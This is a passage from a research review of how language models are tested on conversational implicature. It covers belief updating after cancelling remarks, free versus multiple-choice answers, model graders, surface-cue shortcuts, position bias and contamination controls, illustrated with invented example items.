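A further weakness of the "some" items is that ImplicatureX keeps only cases where the implicature seemed plausible. The items come from a collection studied by Degen in *Investigating the distribution of some (but not all) implicatures*. She asked people how strongly real uses of "some" conveyed "not all", and found that the strength varied a great deal with the linguistic context. Breheny, Sun and Tian, in *Rates of scalar inferences beyond 'some'*, summarise her result as people not finding the "not all" reading around half the time across 1,363 utterances. A model that always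 read "some" as "not all" would therefore get full marks on the ImplicatureX items but misread about half of the uses in ordinary telephone calls.

### After the cancelling remark

Belief update is the strictest of the three scores, because the model has to accept the belief and then lower its probability. In the main comparison, Qwen 3 32B Thinking scored highest, with 76% on the synthetic exchanges and 40% on the natural ones, compared with 90% and 72% for people. Outside that comparison, Llama 3.1 70B scored higher on the synthetic exchanges, with 79%, and four models scored higher on the natural ones, led by Gemma 3 4B with 54%.

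Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty updating beliefs, especially in natural conversation. Dividing each belief-update score by the recognition score gives a different result, because it measures how often a model lowered the probability of a belief it had accepted.

| Who or what answered | Synthetic: accepted | Accepted and lowered | Share | Natural: accepted | Accepted and lowered | Share |
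|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 90% | 99% | 78% | 72% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 32B Thinking | 77% | 76% | 99% | 42% | 40% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 81% | 76% | 95% | 44% | 34% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 66% | 86% | 60% | 36% | 60% |

Qwen 3 32B Thinking updated nearly every belief it had accepted, as people did. Its low score on the natural exchanges comes almost entirely from initially rejecting the belief, which may be partly due to the lean towards "false". The beliefs it accepted may also have been easier to cancel. Llama 3.3 70B had more trouble with the updating step.

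GPT-5.4 Thinking's share is probably too low, because ten answers give only a rough estimate of its confidence. If it answered "true" all ten times before and after the remark, a small fall in its confidence would not show. If it answered "false" all ten times before the remark, the estimated probability could not fall any further.

Unlike the models, people also practised on six examples before they started. They had to try again if they gave a low rating to a belief that nothing had cancelled or a high rating to one that a remark had cancelled.

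### Negation, support and irrelevance

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested whether the kind of remark mattered by replacing the cancelling remarks with three other kinds. The examples below come from a version of Aya's exchange, and the scores are for the natural exchanges.

| Remark | Example | To pass, the model must | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Qwen 3 32B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling | "Though they must be done by now" | Lower the probability | 36% | 84% |
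| Explicit negation | "I'm not saying that you could help" | Lower the probability | 50% | 88% |
| Strengthening | "Maybe go over and ask them?" | Raise the probability | 32% | 68% |
| Irrelevant | "Thankfully, I submitted before my laptop broke" | Give the same verdict as before | 96% | 84% |

Explicit negation helped less than one might expect, and Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues suggest that models have trouble with negation. But GPT-5.4 Thinking had accepted only 44% of these beliefs, so it could hardly lower its acceptance of many of them. The wording also matters, because "I'm not saying that you could help" withdraws the hint without denying that Bo could help, so a listener might reasonably stay undecided. In the "some" items, the explicit remark states the opposite, as in "in fact, all of them showed up", and most models scored above 95%. People did not rate any of these replacement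 remarks, so there are no human scores for comparison.

The researchers also conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than changing them, but the pass criteria make this hard to judge. A model whose probability drops from 0.99 to 0.51 after an irrelevant remark counts as keeping its belief, because the probability is still above one half. A model that starts at 1 cannot pass on a supporting remark, because its probability cannot rise. This may be why Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted 94% of the beliefs in the news text, never raised one after a supporting remark. The smallest Qwen 3 model scored 100% on irrelevant remarks by rejecting every belief before and after the remark.

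### How strict cancellation is as a test

Some shortcuts that work on the recognition task still fail on the cancellation task. A program that always answers "true" fails every cancellation item because its probability never changes, and so does one that judges a belief only by its general plausibility. The two prompts differ only in the added remark, so a consistent fall in probability has to come from that remark.

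The fall can be tiny, though, and it means little unless it is consistent. The smallest Qwen 3 model, which rejected every belief, still passed cancellation on 56% of the synthetic exchanges and 52% of the natural ones, presumably because meaningless fluctuations lower the probability about as often as they raise it. The baseline is therefore about 50% when researchers can read exact probabilities. Requiring the model to switch from "true" to "false" would be stricter but unfair on some items, because a remark can weaken an implicature without removing it. On the natural exchanges, the beliefs that people found likelier before the cancelling remark also tended to seem likelier after it, with a correlation of 0.63.

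A model could also pass by using the cancelling remark alone. "They must be done by now" makes it unlikely that anyone needs help, whatever Aya said before. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues did not test the remark without the earlier utterance. In *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (2020), Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues had already studied inferences that can be weakened or overturned, such as inferring "X flies" from "X is a bird". That inference does not depend on a speaker's intention, and a model that can revise it might revise its inference about the drinks in the same way.

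Grice used cancellation more narrowly. Walczak (2016) explains in *On explicatures, cancellability and cancellation* that it was one of several ways for a theorist to identify an implicature, and that passing the test did not prove something was one. People who know that Macbeth was hallucinating can say that he "saw Banquo" without suggesting that Banquo was there, yet Grice still thought the existence of the thing seen might be part of what "see" means. Walczak argues that cancellation is a thought experiment and has nothing to do with what speakers do in actual conversations. ImplicatureX makes cancellation part of a conversation, so it also matters whether the remark is natural to say. According to *How to cancel an implicature* (2013), a speaker can acceptably cancel a scalar implicature only by taking up a different question from the one just discussed. The linguists who checked ImplicatureX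 judged whether each remark cancelled the implicature, which is a different question from whether a speaker would naturally say it.

Reasoning improves cancellation scores but can also lower recognition scores. When Kou and colleagues reran the "some" items on Qwen3-8B and let it reason freely, cancellation rose from 46% to 94% and recognition fell from 100% to 65%. In a related experiment on "some", they interrupted the same model's reasoning at various points and made it answer. It drew the implicature 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% after it had finished reasoning, even though the speaker had said nothing to cancel the implicature. A higher cancellation score may therefore reflect a general shift towards literal readings as well as closer attention to what the speaker added.

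Context can also cancel an implicature, which ImplicatureX leaves out. If someone has looked at only a few of the objects in a room, saying that some are red doesn't imply that the rest are not. Kou and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which the speaker had either checked everything or checked only part. A panel of annotators reviewed 24 of them and found "some" misleading whenever the speaker knew that all was true, and acceptable whenever the speaker had not checked everything. How much the speaker had checked made little difference to most models' answers. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B drew the implicature only 4 points more often when the speaker had full knowledge, but for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the gap was 84 points with little reasoning and 62.5 points with a lot.

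*When Contextual Inference Fails (2026)* examines how models handle such doubts when following instructions from two different speakers. Two of the three models adjusted their confidence to the speaker, and did so only when the instruction required an inference from context. But this did not reliably lead them to ask for clarification when they needed it. Models either guessed with high confidence or asked unnecessary questions of a speaker they could have relied on.

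## Choosing an interpretation compared with producing one

When Aya mentions that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, Bo has to work out her meaning unaided. ImplicatureX puts the implied belief in the question, and most of the earlier tests put it among the options. A model that recognises the right interpretation in these tests might still be unable to state it unprompted, or to reply sensibly to the speaker. The results described earlier differ on whether producing an interpretation is harder than choosing one. CausalLM chose well but explained badly on SwordsmanImp, while models in the Korean test did much better on the maxim of relation when they were given no options.

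### Replying to a non-literal remark

*Is the Pope Catholic? Yes, the Pope is Catholic* (Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) tested the replies a model writes. It used PragMega's stories about indirect speech, irony, maxims and metaphor, and had the model write the listener's next line. In one story, Annie asks Kelly how many books she plans to read this summer, and Kelly exaggerates by saying a million.

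To grade the model's reply, the researchers had GPT-4 write two other versions of the conversation. In one, Kelly says directly that she wants to read a lot, and Annie replies, "That sounds like a great plan." In the other, Kelly really means a million, and Annie replies, "That's quite an ambitious reading list." The model passes if its own reply is closer to the first:

similarity(model's reply, reply to intended meaning) > similarity(model's reply, reply to literal meaning)

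Without answer options, guessing would score 50%, and the five models tested, all now obsolete, averaged between 50% and 55%. They did best on indirect speech and worst on the maxims, where they scored below chance. The same models scored higher on the maxims when they had four answer options to choose from. Guessing would score only 25% in that format, so the gap relative to chance is wider than the raw scores suggest. On the other tasks, the difference between the two formats varied from model to model.

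The low score on the maxims may reflect the grading rule as much as the models. The rule works only if a listener who understands a hint answers as if the speaker had said it outright. That holds for a hinted request to close the window, but not for an evasion. When Jane answers a question about a man by praising the latte, a tactful friend who takes the hint will talk about coffee, and so will someone who takes her literally. The reply that passes is something like "Sorry, I shouldn't have asked", which shows understanding but is less tactful. Annie's "ambitious reading list" could also be a joke from someone who knows that Kelly is exaggerating.

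A further experiment separates understanding the speaker from writing the reply. Mistral-7B scored 60% when it first wrote out what it thought the speaker meant. It scored 75% when the researchers told it the speaker's meaning and the kind of language used, so better interpretation would have helped. The remaining failures must come from how the model used that information or how GPT-4 graded the reply, since the prompt already contained the speaker's meaning.

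### People and models as graders

Nine students also judged whether Mistral's replies reflected what the speaker meant. Yerukola and colleagues compared the students' judgments with GPT-4's and with an automatic measure based on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent a text. The last column shows agreement corrected for chance.

| Compared with a student's verdicts | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
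|---|---|---|
| Another student | 80% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Embeddings | 74% | 0.46 |

If the two verdicts are about equally common, two graders who ignored the replies would still agree half of the time, which is why 80% shrinks so much:

(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

GPT-4 agreed with a student nearly as often as another student did, and the researchers used it for the rest of their experiments. But the students disagreed about one reply in five, so no grader could have agreed with all of them.

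Random grading errors also pull every score towards 50%. Suppose a model deserves 80% and the grader gets 15% of the verdicts wrong:

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71

Errors like these can hide differences between good models, but they can't push a score below 50%. The below-chance results on the maxims need another explanation, such as that the models reply literally or how the rule treats tact.

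A grader can also favour a style of answer. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain remarks instead of replying to them. Each item gives a line and two possible replies. For example, one colleague asks another on a Friday, "Are you going to the gym?", and the other answers either "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model explains what the speaker intends by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other.

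GPT-4o wrote 1,298 such items with reference explanations, and three of the researchers kept the 650 they all approved. Swapping the two replies doubled the number to 1,300. GPT-4.1 then scored each model's explanation out of ten against the reference. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6. After preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to produce the kind that people or other models prefer, scores were generally 8 or higher. In direct comparisons, GPT-4.1 preferred the fully trained version to the base model 80% to 90% of the time.

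In *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had already compared choosing from given options with responding freely to social situations. They graded the free responses against reference answers and by preference. Yu and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that preference optimisation improves pragmatic ability with almost no loss of general performance, and they consider their own results to support that finding.

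Some of this improvement may be in presentation. Preference optimisation trains models to write answers that a judge will like, and here another judge scores them. A clear, well-organised paragraph could earn a higher mark than a rambling one that identifies the same intention. Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's scores with those of two trained annotators, who rated 50 explanations from each stage of training. The correlation with human scores was about 0.85 for the two earlier stages but 0.65 for the final one. Most explanations from the final stage scored well, and correlations tend to be lower when scores vary less. The lower correlation also means that GPT-4.1 was least reliable at ranking the best answers.

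Arai and Ren cite Yu and colleagues, along with the study of replies, as having established that multiple choice is inadequate for testing pragmatics. That overstates what Yu and colleagues showed, since they did not give the same items in both formats. They object that a yes-or-no test like LUDWIG may oversimplify context and reasoning. When they ran LUDWIG on newer base models, OLMo-2 32B scored 75.5%, compared with 57.7% for GPT-3 in the original study. So the yes-or-no test, like the free explanations, showed that newer base models had some grasp of implicature.

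### Giving clues and guessing from them

Researchers can also grade free answers by using them in a game and measuring whether they work. *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the game Wavelength, in which one player sees a target between 0 and 100 on a scale such as "hot" to "cold" and gives a short clue, and the other player guesses the number. For a target of 70 on that scale, the clue "early winter" led people to guess 76 on average.

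The test has 100 problems, and 708 people took part in collecting the data. The largest models guessed almost as accurately as people, and the best in each family made guesses that correlated above 0.9 with people's average guesses.

Giving clues was harder. On a scale from "short" to "long" with a target of 60, the open model Qwen3 32B offered "jeans", and people guessed 84. The human clue, "Hollywood movie", led them to 59. The researchers improved the model's clues with a method from rational speech act theory, which treats conversation as a speaker and a listener reasoning about each other. The model proposed 32 clues, and the method weighted each one by how likely a simulated listener would be to guess the target from it:

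P(clue chosen | target) ∝ P(model proposes clue | target) × P(listener guesses target | clue)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model proposes "jeans" with probability 0.6 and "Hollywood movie" with probability 0.2, and that a listener would guess 60 with probability 0.05 from "jeans" and 0.30 from "Hollywood movie". Multiplying the two probabilities for each phrase gives 0.03 for "jeans" and 0.06 for "Hollywood movie", so "Hollywood movie" is twice as likely to be chosen, even though the model was three times as likely to propose "jeans".

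The table gives the average distance between the guess and the target, so lower is better. All the model's clues come from Qwen3 32B.

| Who guessed | Model's clue, no reasoning | With reasoning | Reasoning and simulated listener | Human clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.4 | 12.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.2 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| People | 15.5 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

The last column shows how well each guesser interpreted human clues, and Qwen was less than a point behind people. The bottom row shows how well people understood each set of clues, and they scored more than five points lower on the clues Qwen wrote with reasoning than on human ones. A test of interpretation alone would have missed most of this difference.

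The table also shows that a model can overrate its own work. Qwen's best clues beat the human ones by three points when Qwen was the guesser, but lost by nearly three when people guessed. Qiu and colleagues warn that models tend to favour their own responses, and the simulated listener probably made this worse by selecting clues that a model would understand. All three guessers still ranked the model's three methods in the same order. A model grader may therefore be good enough for comparing versions of one system, even when it misjudges how that system compares with people.

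The human clues had their own advantage, because each was the best of six. For each problem, the researchers collected five clues from participants and wrote one themselves, then had 15 people guess from each and kept the clue that worked best. An ordinary person's first clue would probably do worse than the clues in the human column.

### Judging and producing on the same items

*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compares the two abilities item by item, though not on implicature. Some of its tasks concern presuppositions, which are things a remark takes for granted. "How old is the current king of France?" presupposes that France has a king, and a good reply points out that it doesn't. Others ask for the right word in a sentence, such as "the sun" rather than "a sun", or for a word that makes a logical conclusion valid.

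Many of the 14 models were better at judging an answer than at producing one. On the word-choice items, for example, Qwen3-14B was 56 points more accurate when judging. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time and were 14 and 18 points less accurate when judging whether a sentence was appropriate, so producing an answer is not always harder, at least when the answer is one word. The prompt gave the models two words to choose from, so both tasks in this part of the study were a kind of multiple choice.

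Success at one task often failed to predict success at the other. GPT-4o supplied the right word for 64% of the items it judged correctly and for all of the items it judged wrongly. By contrast, on one set of questions with false presuppositions, it replied correctly to 97% of the items it judged correctly and 3% of those it judged wrongly. This near-perfect match may not reflect skill at judging. If GPT-4o was judging its own replies and said that nearly all of them rejected the false assumption, its judgement would be right whenever its reply was right.

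Sieker and Zarrieß also found that models are unreliable graders because their verdicts can be in a form that the scoring program can't read. On the logic items, the program could read only 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts, so the model's measured accuracy as a judge was 5%. Its judgements on the word-choice items were 82% accurate, so a grader needs checking separately on each task.

### What answer options make possible

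Multiple choice is still useful for some purposes. Arai and Ren defend it by citing three advantages that are hard to match with free answers.

Having a model choose an interpretation gives researchers more control than having it produce one. With DRInQ's fixed questions, they can see directly whether a new context changes the model's choice. If the model writes freely, its wording will change, and someone has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing.

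A program can also score thousands of multiple-choice answers cheaply and consistently, whereas Qiu and colleagues spent about $150 on human guesses for one model's clues. Using another model as the grader saves money, but changing the grader can change the result, as it did with Qwen's clues.

Multiple-choice options also show which wrong reading a model chose. In PILAPS, weaker models chose more literal readings than people did, a finding that depends on every item having a literal option. A poor free reply is harder to diagnose. If a model answers Jane with a remark about coffee, a grader can't tell whether it understood the hint.

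Arai and Ren present their test as a minimum standard, to be used alongside tests of free answers. This is reasonable, since a model that can't recognise the right interpretation among the options seems unlikely to produce it unaided. But the Korean results on relation suggest that a tempting literal option can make a model fail an item it would have explained correctly in a free answer.

### What answer options take away

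The main objection is that the answer options supply interpretations a listener would have to think of. Leslie has to think of the possibility that Jane doesn't want to discuss the man, while a model taking the test is given it as an option. Yerukola and colleagues suggest that this helps because the options show what form the answer should take and can be compared with one another. A model can also reject three options and so choose an interpretation it would never have produced.

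A single keyed answer also hides reasonable disagreement. DRInQ excluded about 19% of the items because raters did not agree on them. This makes the key more dependable, but it removes remarks that people interpret differently, and a conversational assistant will encounter those too.

Wavelength keeps some of that disagreement because the researchers collected 40 human guesses for each problem. For "early winter", Qiu and colleagues consider anything from about 60 to 80 sensible. A model that always guesses 70 could match the human average without reflecting the range of reasonable answers. The researchers therefore also compared the full spread of guesses, and found that the models' guesses varied less than people's, even when the averages were close.

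Free answers don't by themselves remove the problem with answer keys. GPT-4 wrote the reference replies about Kelly's books, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations of the gym remarks. A grader who compares every answer with one such reference may reject a good interpretation that the reference doesn't include. For example, a free answer could say that Marcie is teasing her husband when she promises him an egg "cooked in hot water", but it would earn credit only if the grader was allowed to accept more than the official explanation.

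## Surface cues that can answer the questions, and how to test for them

A model can often pick the right option in an implicature test without working out what the speaker meant. Existing tests contain at least seven surface cues that make this possible, and each has a control that would reveal it.

| Surface cue | How it leads to the right option | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The literal option is always wrong | The model rules out whatever restates the remark | Add remarks that mean only what they say |
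| The belief is plausible anyway | The model accepts it from general knowledge | Remove the remark and its context |
| The remark is a stock phrase | The model has learned one meaning for "I am getting cold" | Use the phrase where it means something else |
| Options share words with the item | The model picks the option that repeats the item's words, or avoids it | Give all the options similar overlap |
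| The right answer differs in length, tone or detail | The model picks the longest option, or the one with a hidden motive | Show only the options |
| Position or label | The model favours "1" or "A", and the right answer is often there | Move the right answer through every position |
| The item is familiar | The model saw the answer, or the script, in training | Write new items, or alter an old one so that its answer changes |

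A model can combine these cues. If it ruled out the literal option on a PragMega maxims item and rejected one distractor because of its wording, it would have an even chance of answering correctly without inferring the speaker's motive.

Words shared between a remark and an answer option can raise or lower a model's score. In the GRICE dialogues, the right option repeats most of the reply, so matching words is a good strategy. In PILAPS, the option that resembles the remark is usually the literal one, and Cao and colleagues suggest that this similarity draws models towards it. On the constructed stories about indirect speech and irony, more than 84% of the models' mistakes were literal in both languages. A surface cue can therefore make a model look worse at implicature than it is. But a model that had learned to avoid the option most like the remark would do well on the same items. Rewording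 the literal options would test both possibilities, but Cao and colleagues did not try it.

In SwordsmanImp, the right answer is longer on average than the wrong ones, so length may also reveal it. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested whether longer ImplicatureX items were harder by comparing the number of words in each part of an item with the probability that Llama 3.3 70B gave to the implied belief. Most correlations were close to zero, and the largest was 0.28. Long prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the low scores, but this comparison can't show whether length reveals the right answer in tests with competing options.

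### What the options give away

Most research on these shortcuts uses tests of factual knowledge. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answer from the options alone. Tested on items it had not seen, again without the questions, the model scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing would earn 25%, and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

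On MMLU-Pro, it scored 41%, while guessing would score 10%. MMLU-Pro expands MMLU's four options to ten, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones. The researchers suspect that options written by language models make the shortcut more effective. If so, the risk is greatest when the right and wrong options come from different sources. They do in the humour items in PILAPS's sitcom dialogues, where the right punchline comes from the script and the PILAPS researchers wrote the others. DRInQ should be less exposed, since GPT-4o wrote both the right and wrong comments.

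Without that training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The higher figure measures how well a program can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the lower figure is closer to what the model could score from the options alone in an ordinary test.

Stronger models can do well without seeing the questions, even with no special training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models 1,000 items from each of three tests, with and without the questions. On ARC, a school science test with mostly four options per question, GPT-5 got 55.7% right from the options alone. Letting the models reason before answering significantly raised accuracy on the complete items in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and test, but on the options alone in only 15.

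Balepur and colleagues also read 180 of the models' written explanations for ARC. Some strategies were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In other cases, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed what the question had been. One item asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only thing that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the right answer from the options alone.

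The explanations may not describe how the models chose their answers, although they passed several checks. In one check, GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its explanation more than 90% of the time.

None of the implicature benchmarks with written interpretations as options reports this test. The nearest equivalent is in ImplicatureX, where the model saw only the implied belief and judged whether it was true. The test would be easy to run on PragMega, but the results for a single phenomenon would be hard to interpret. With 20 four-option items, a program that guessed would get 8 or more right about one time in ten, so a score of 40% would be weak evidence of a cue. Twenty items are also too few to train a model on some and test it on the rest. MultiPragEval, with 300 questions in each language, and DRInQ, with 819 items, would be more suitable.

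### Order and labels

Shuffling the options once stops the right answer from always being in the same place, but doesn't show how much the order affects a particular model. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more thorough method that puts the right answer in each position in turn. An item with four options then has four versions, and a model that always answers "A" gets only one right.

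Average accuracy can still hide unstable answers. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) tested four models on MMLU and the harder part of ARC, using two measures of sensitivity to the order of the answer options. The first, flip rate, measures how unstable the answers to individual questions are when the order changes, and the second measures how unevenly a model performs across answer positions. A model that switched answers at random would have a high flip rate without favouring any position.

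Neither measure consistently rose or fell with accuracy. For a GPT model on MMLU, a two-stage prompt reduced both kinds of sensitivity without significantly changing the score. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy on a benchmark even if one has settled interpretations and the other's choices depend partly on the order.

PragMega, the Korean test and ImplicatureX all vary the order of the options, which makes the average scores fairer. But Hu et al. and Spinoso-Di Piano et al. averaged over the orders without reporting how often a new order changed a model's answer. That figure would be useful for items with two defensible readings.

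### Taking the options away

Withholding the answer options removes the cues they contain. It usually lowers scores on factual questions, and weaker models tend to lose more. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions about the news averaged 11 points higher with multiple choice than with free response, and GPT-4o mini's averaged 21 points higher. The comparison used the highest of three graders' free-response scores, so one unusually strict grader can't explain the difference.

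*From Small to Large* (2026) found a similar pattern with twelve models on four medical tests. The larger models outscored smaller models from the same companies by 10.1 points with answer options and 13.4 points without them. The gap was wider without options in all six pairs of models.

Researchers can grade a model's written answers by answer matching. The model being tested answers the question without seeing any options, and a second model decides whether the response means the same as a reference answer. This is easier for the second model than judging the response from its own knowledge.

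*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* tested the method on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. The researchers measured agreement with the program on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| How the researchers graded the model | Agreement with the correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
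| DeepSeek V3, with a reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, with a reference answer | 0.97 |

Most of the disagreements under multiple choice were cases where the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer itself.

Matching a model's written answer to a multiple-choice option can introduce errors. Hanna and Feng had models write an answer first, then matched it to one of the options. When the models could not see the options, accuracy fell significantly if answers were matched by similarity of meaning, and fell less if a language model matched them. Some of the drop in such experiments can therefore come from the matching method rather than the model being tested.

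Answer matching is harder to use for implicature than for mathematics, because each question must be specific enough to have one right answer, however it is worded. A question such as "Why has Jane responded like this?" has several good answers, so the matcher would need a list of acceptable interpretations.

Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score explanations against a reference, which is close to answer matching. The Korean test asked questions both with and without answer options. Models did much better on the maxim of relation without options, the opposite of the usual result for factual questions.

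### Items seen in training

Contamination means that test items appear in a model's training data. The model may then have memorized the answer, or enough of the source to answer without making the inference. The risk is high for the older implicature tests, whose items have been public for years.

Researchers can look for contamination by asking a model to reconstruct a missing part of a test item. In *From Small to Large*, the strongest models reconstructed about 25% of medical questions when shown only the four answer options. Models that reconstructed more questions also scored higher. This could be a sign of memorisation, but the paper points out that easy questions are also easier to reconstruct.

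A model can also reconstruct a missing question by inferring it from the answer options. Balepur and colleagues found that a model's guess at the missing ARC question had the same meaning as the original 83% of the time when the model then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. None of the guesses matched the original word for word, though this doesn't rule out memory. Reconstructing the item about Jane's latte would be even weaker evidence of memorization, because its four options reveal so much of the story.

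A better control is to compare old items with new ones that test the same thing. PILAPS allows a rough comparison, since Cao and colleagues wrote new Chinese adaptations of the public PragMega stories. If models had relied heavily on memory of the English items, they should have done worse on the adaptations. All four Chinese models did better, by 1.5 to 5.3 points on average across the seven tasks. Gemini lost about 3 points, and the three Llama models lost 11 to 20.

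The Chinese models' results are evidence against a large effect of memory, but not proof. If a model reads Chinese better than English, that advantage could outweigh the disadvantage of unfamiliar items. A model might also recognise an English story in translation. New items in English would avoid both problems.

Replacing names, as PILAPS does in its sitcom dialogues, is a weaker control for memorisation than changing a known story just enough to change its answer. A model that has memorised the old answer will tend to get the new version wrong.

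### One item in five versions

A new item shows how these controls work together. Marta serves soup in her new bowls and asks her brother Ivo what he thinks of the soup. He says, "The bowls are lovely." The test question is what Ivo means.

- A: He doesn't much like the soup.
- B: He finds the bowls attractive.
- C: He wants to borrow the bowls.
- D: He would like some more soup.

The right answer is A, because Ivo avoided the question and praised something else. One model might work this out, while another might have learned that the right option in such tests usually expresses hidden criticism or reluctance.

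| Version | What the model sees | Model that infers | Model that follows the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The whole item | A | A |
| No context | Ivo's remark, the question and the options | B | A |
| No utterance | The story without Ivo's reply, the question and the options | A or D, without much confidence | A |
| Options only | The four options | No firm preference | A |
| Changed context | Marta asks about the bowls instead of the soup | B | A |

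The full item doesn't distinguish the two models. Without the context, Ivo's remark is an ordinary compliment, so a good reasoner should no longer choose the original answer. Without his reply, A and D are the most likely guesses because they are the only options about the soup.

Results from the options-only version are harder to interpret. A capable model might infer a meal from two options about soup and two about bowls, then guess that somebody is being tactful. One correct answer would mean little, but a model that answered most of a large set of such items correctly would be using information in the options.

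The changed context gives the clearest result. It forms a minimal pair with the full item, since only one word of the story changes, from "soup" to "bowls". The model that looks for hidden criticism now gets the item wrong. A model that simply matches words would fail in the opposite way, by choosing B both times. A researcher can catch both by giving credit only when a model gets both versions right. Guessing would then succeed about 6% of the time:

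1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16

A model could still pass the pair by choosing the criticism whenever Ivo's reply doesn't repeat the noun in Marta's question. A third version, in which Marta asks what Ivo thinks of the table she has laid, would catch this. "The bowls are lovely" now answers her question without repeating "table", so B is right again.

### Which controls researchers have run

The next table lists controls run on each benchmark's own items or on versions of them. MultiPragEval's row includes the earlier Korean test. A dash means the published studies described above report no such control.

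| Benchmark | Part of the item removed | Part of the item changed | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUDWIG | Question or reply | Prompt wording | – |
| PragMega | Story | Scrambled stories; sincere versions of the ironic ones | Replies to the speaker |
| SwordsmanImp | – | – | Explanations of 32 dialogues |
| PILAPS | – | Instructions | – |
| MultiPragEval | – | Separate questions with literal answers | Descriptions of the meaning, in Korean |
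| DRInQ | – | Context around a fixed question | – |
| ImplicatureX | Context and utterance together | The follow-up remark | – |

PragMega has the widest range of controls, partly because several groups have reused its items. SwordsmanImp, PILAPS, MultiPragEval and DRInQ have no removal test. An options-only score would be useful for all four, because each has items with wrong interpretations written out in full. But it would mean little for PILAPS's coherence items and most of its yes-or-no replies, whose options contain nothing specific to the item.

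DRInQ is unusual because its design depends on context. For a sample of contexts, Arai and Ren asked people how much each one changed their reading of the question, but they didn't test whether models could choose the right comment without the context. A model without the context should usually fall back on the question's ordinary meaning. If it still chose the less obvious comment that raters had picked after seeing the context, something in the options would be revealing the answer.

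### What partial-input tests leave open

If a model can find the right answer from only part of an item, that part contains a cue to the answer. The model may still use the whole item when all of it is available.

The two scores do set a minimum for how many items depended on the removed part. If a model gets 80% right with the full items and 45% with part of them removed, the missing part must have mattered on at least 35% of the items, since the model got those right only with the full text. On the news text in ImplicatureX, GPT-5.4 Thinking accepted 26 of the 31 implied beliefs after reading the passage and 14 without it, so the passage, or the change in the question's wording, made the difference on at least 12. We can't tell from these totals how the model answered the other 14.

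A low partial-input score doesn't prove that a test is free of cues, because another program might find one. HellaSwag, a test in which models choose how a passage continues, was known to have answers that models could find from the options alone. Researchers selected a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag, on which models did worse when prompted with only the options. But a model trained with the method in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* scored 93% on GoldenSwag from the options alone, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

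Removing part of an item can change which answer is reasonable, as it does with Ivo's compliment, so a fall in accuracy can also show good judgement. Human answers to the reduced items would help identify these cases, but PragMega is the only benchmark in the table that has them.

People also use cues, such as the familiarity of "I am getting cold" as a request. A listener who responds by closing the window has understood the speaker, even if mostly by habit, and Grice's theory allows for this. The same habit leads to a mistake when the speaker has just come in from the heat and is enjoying the breeze.
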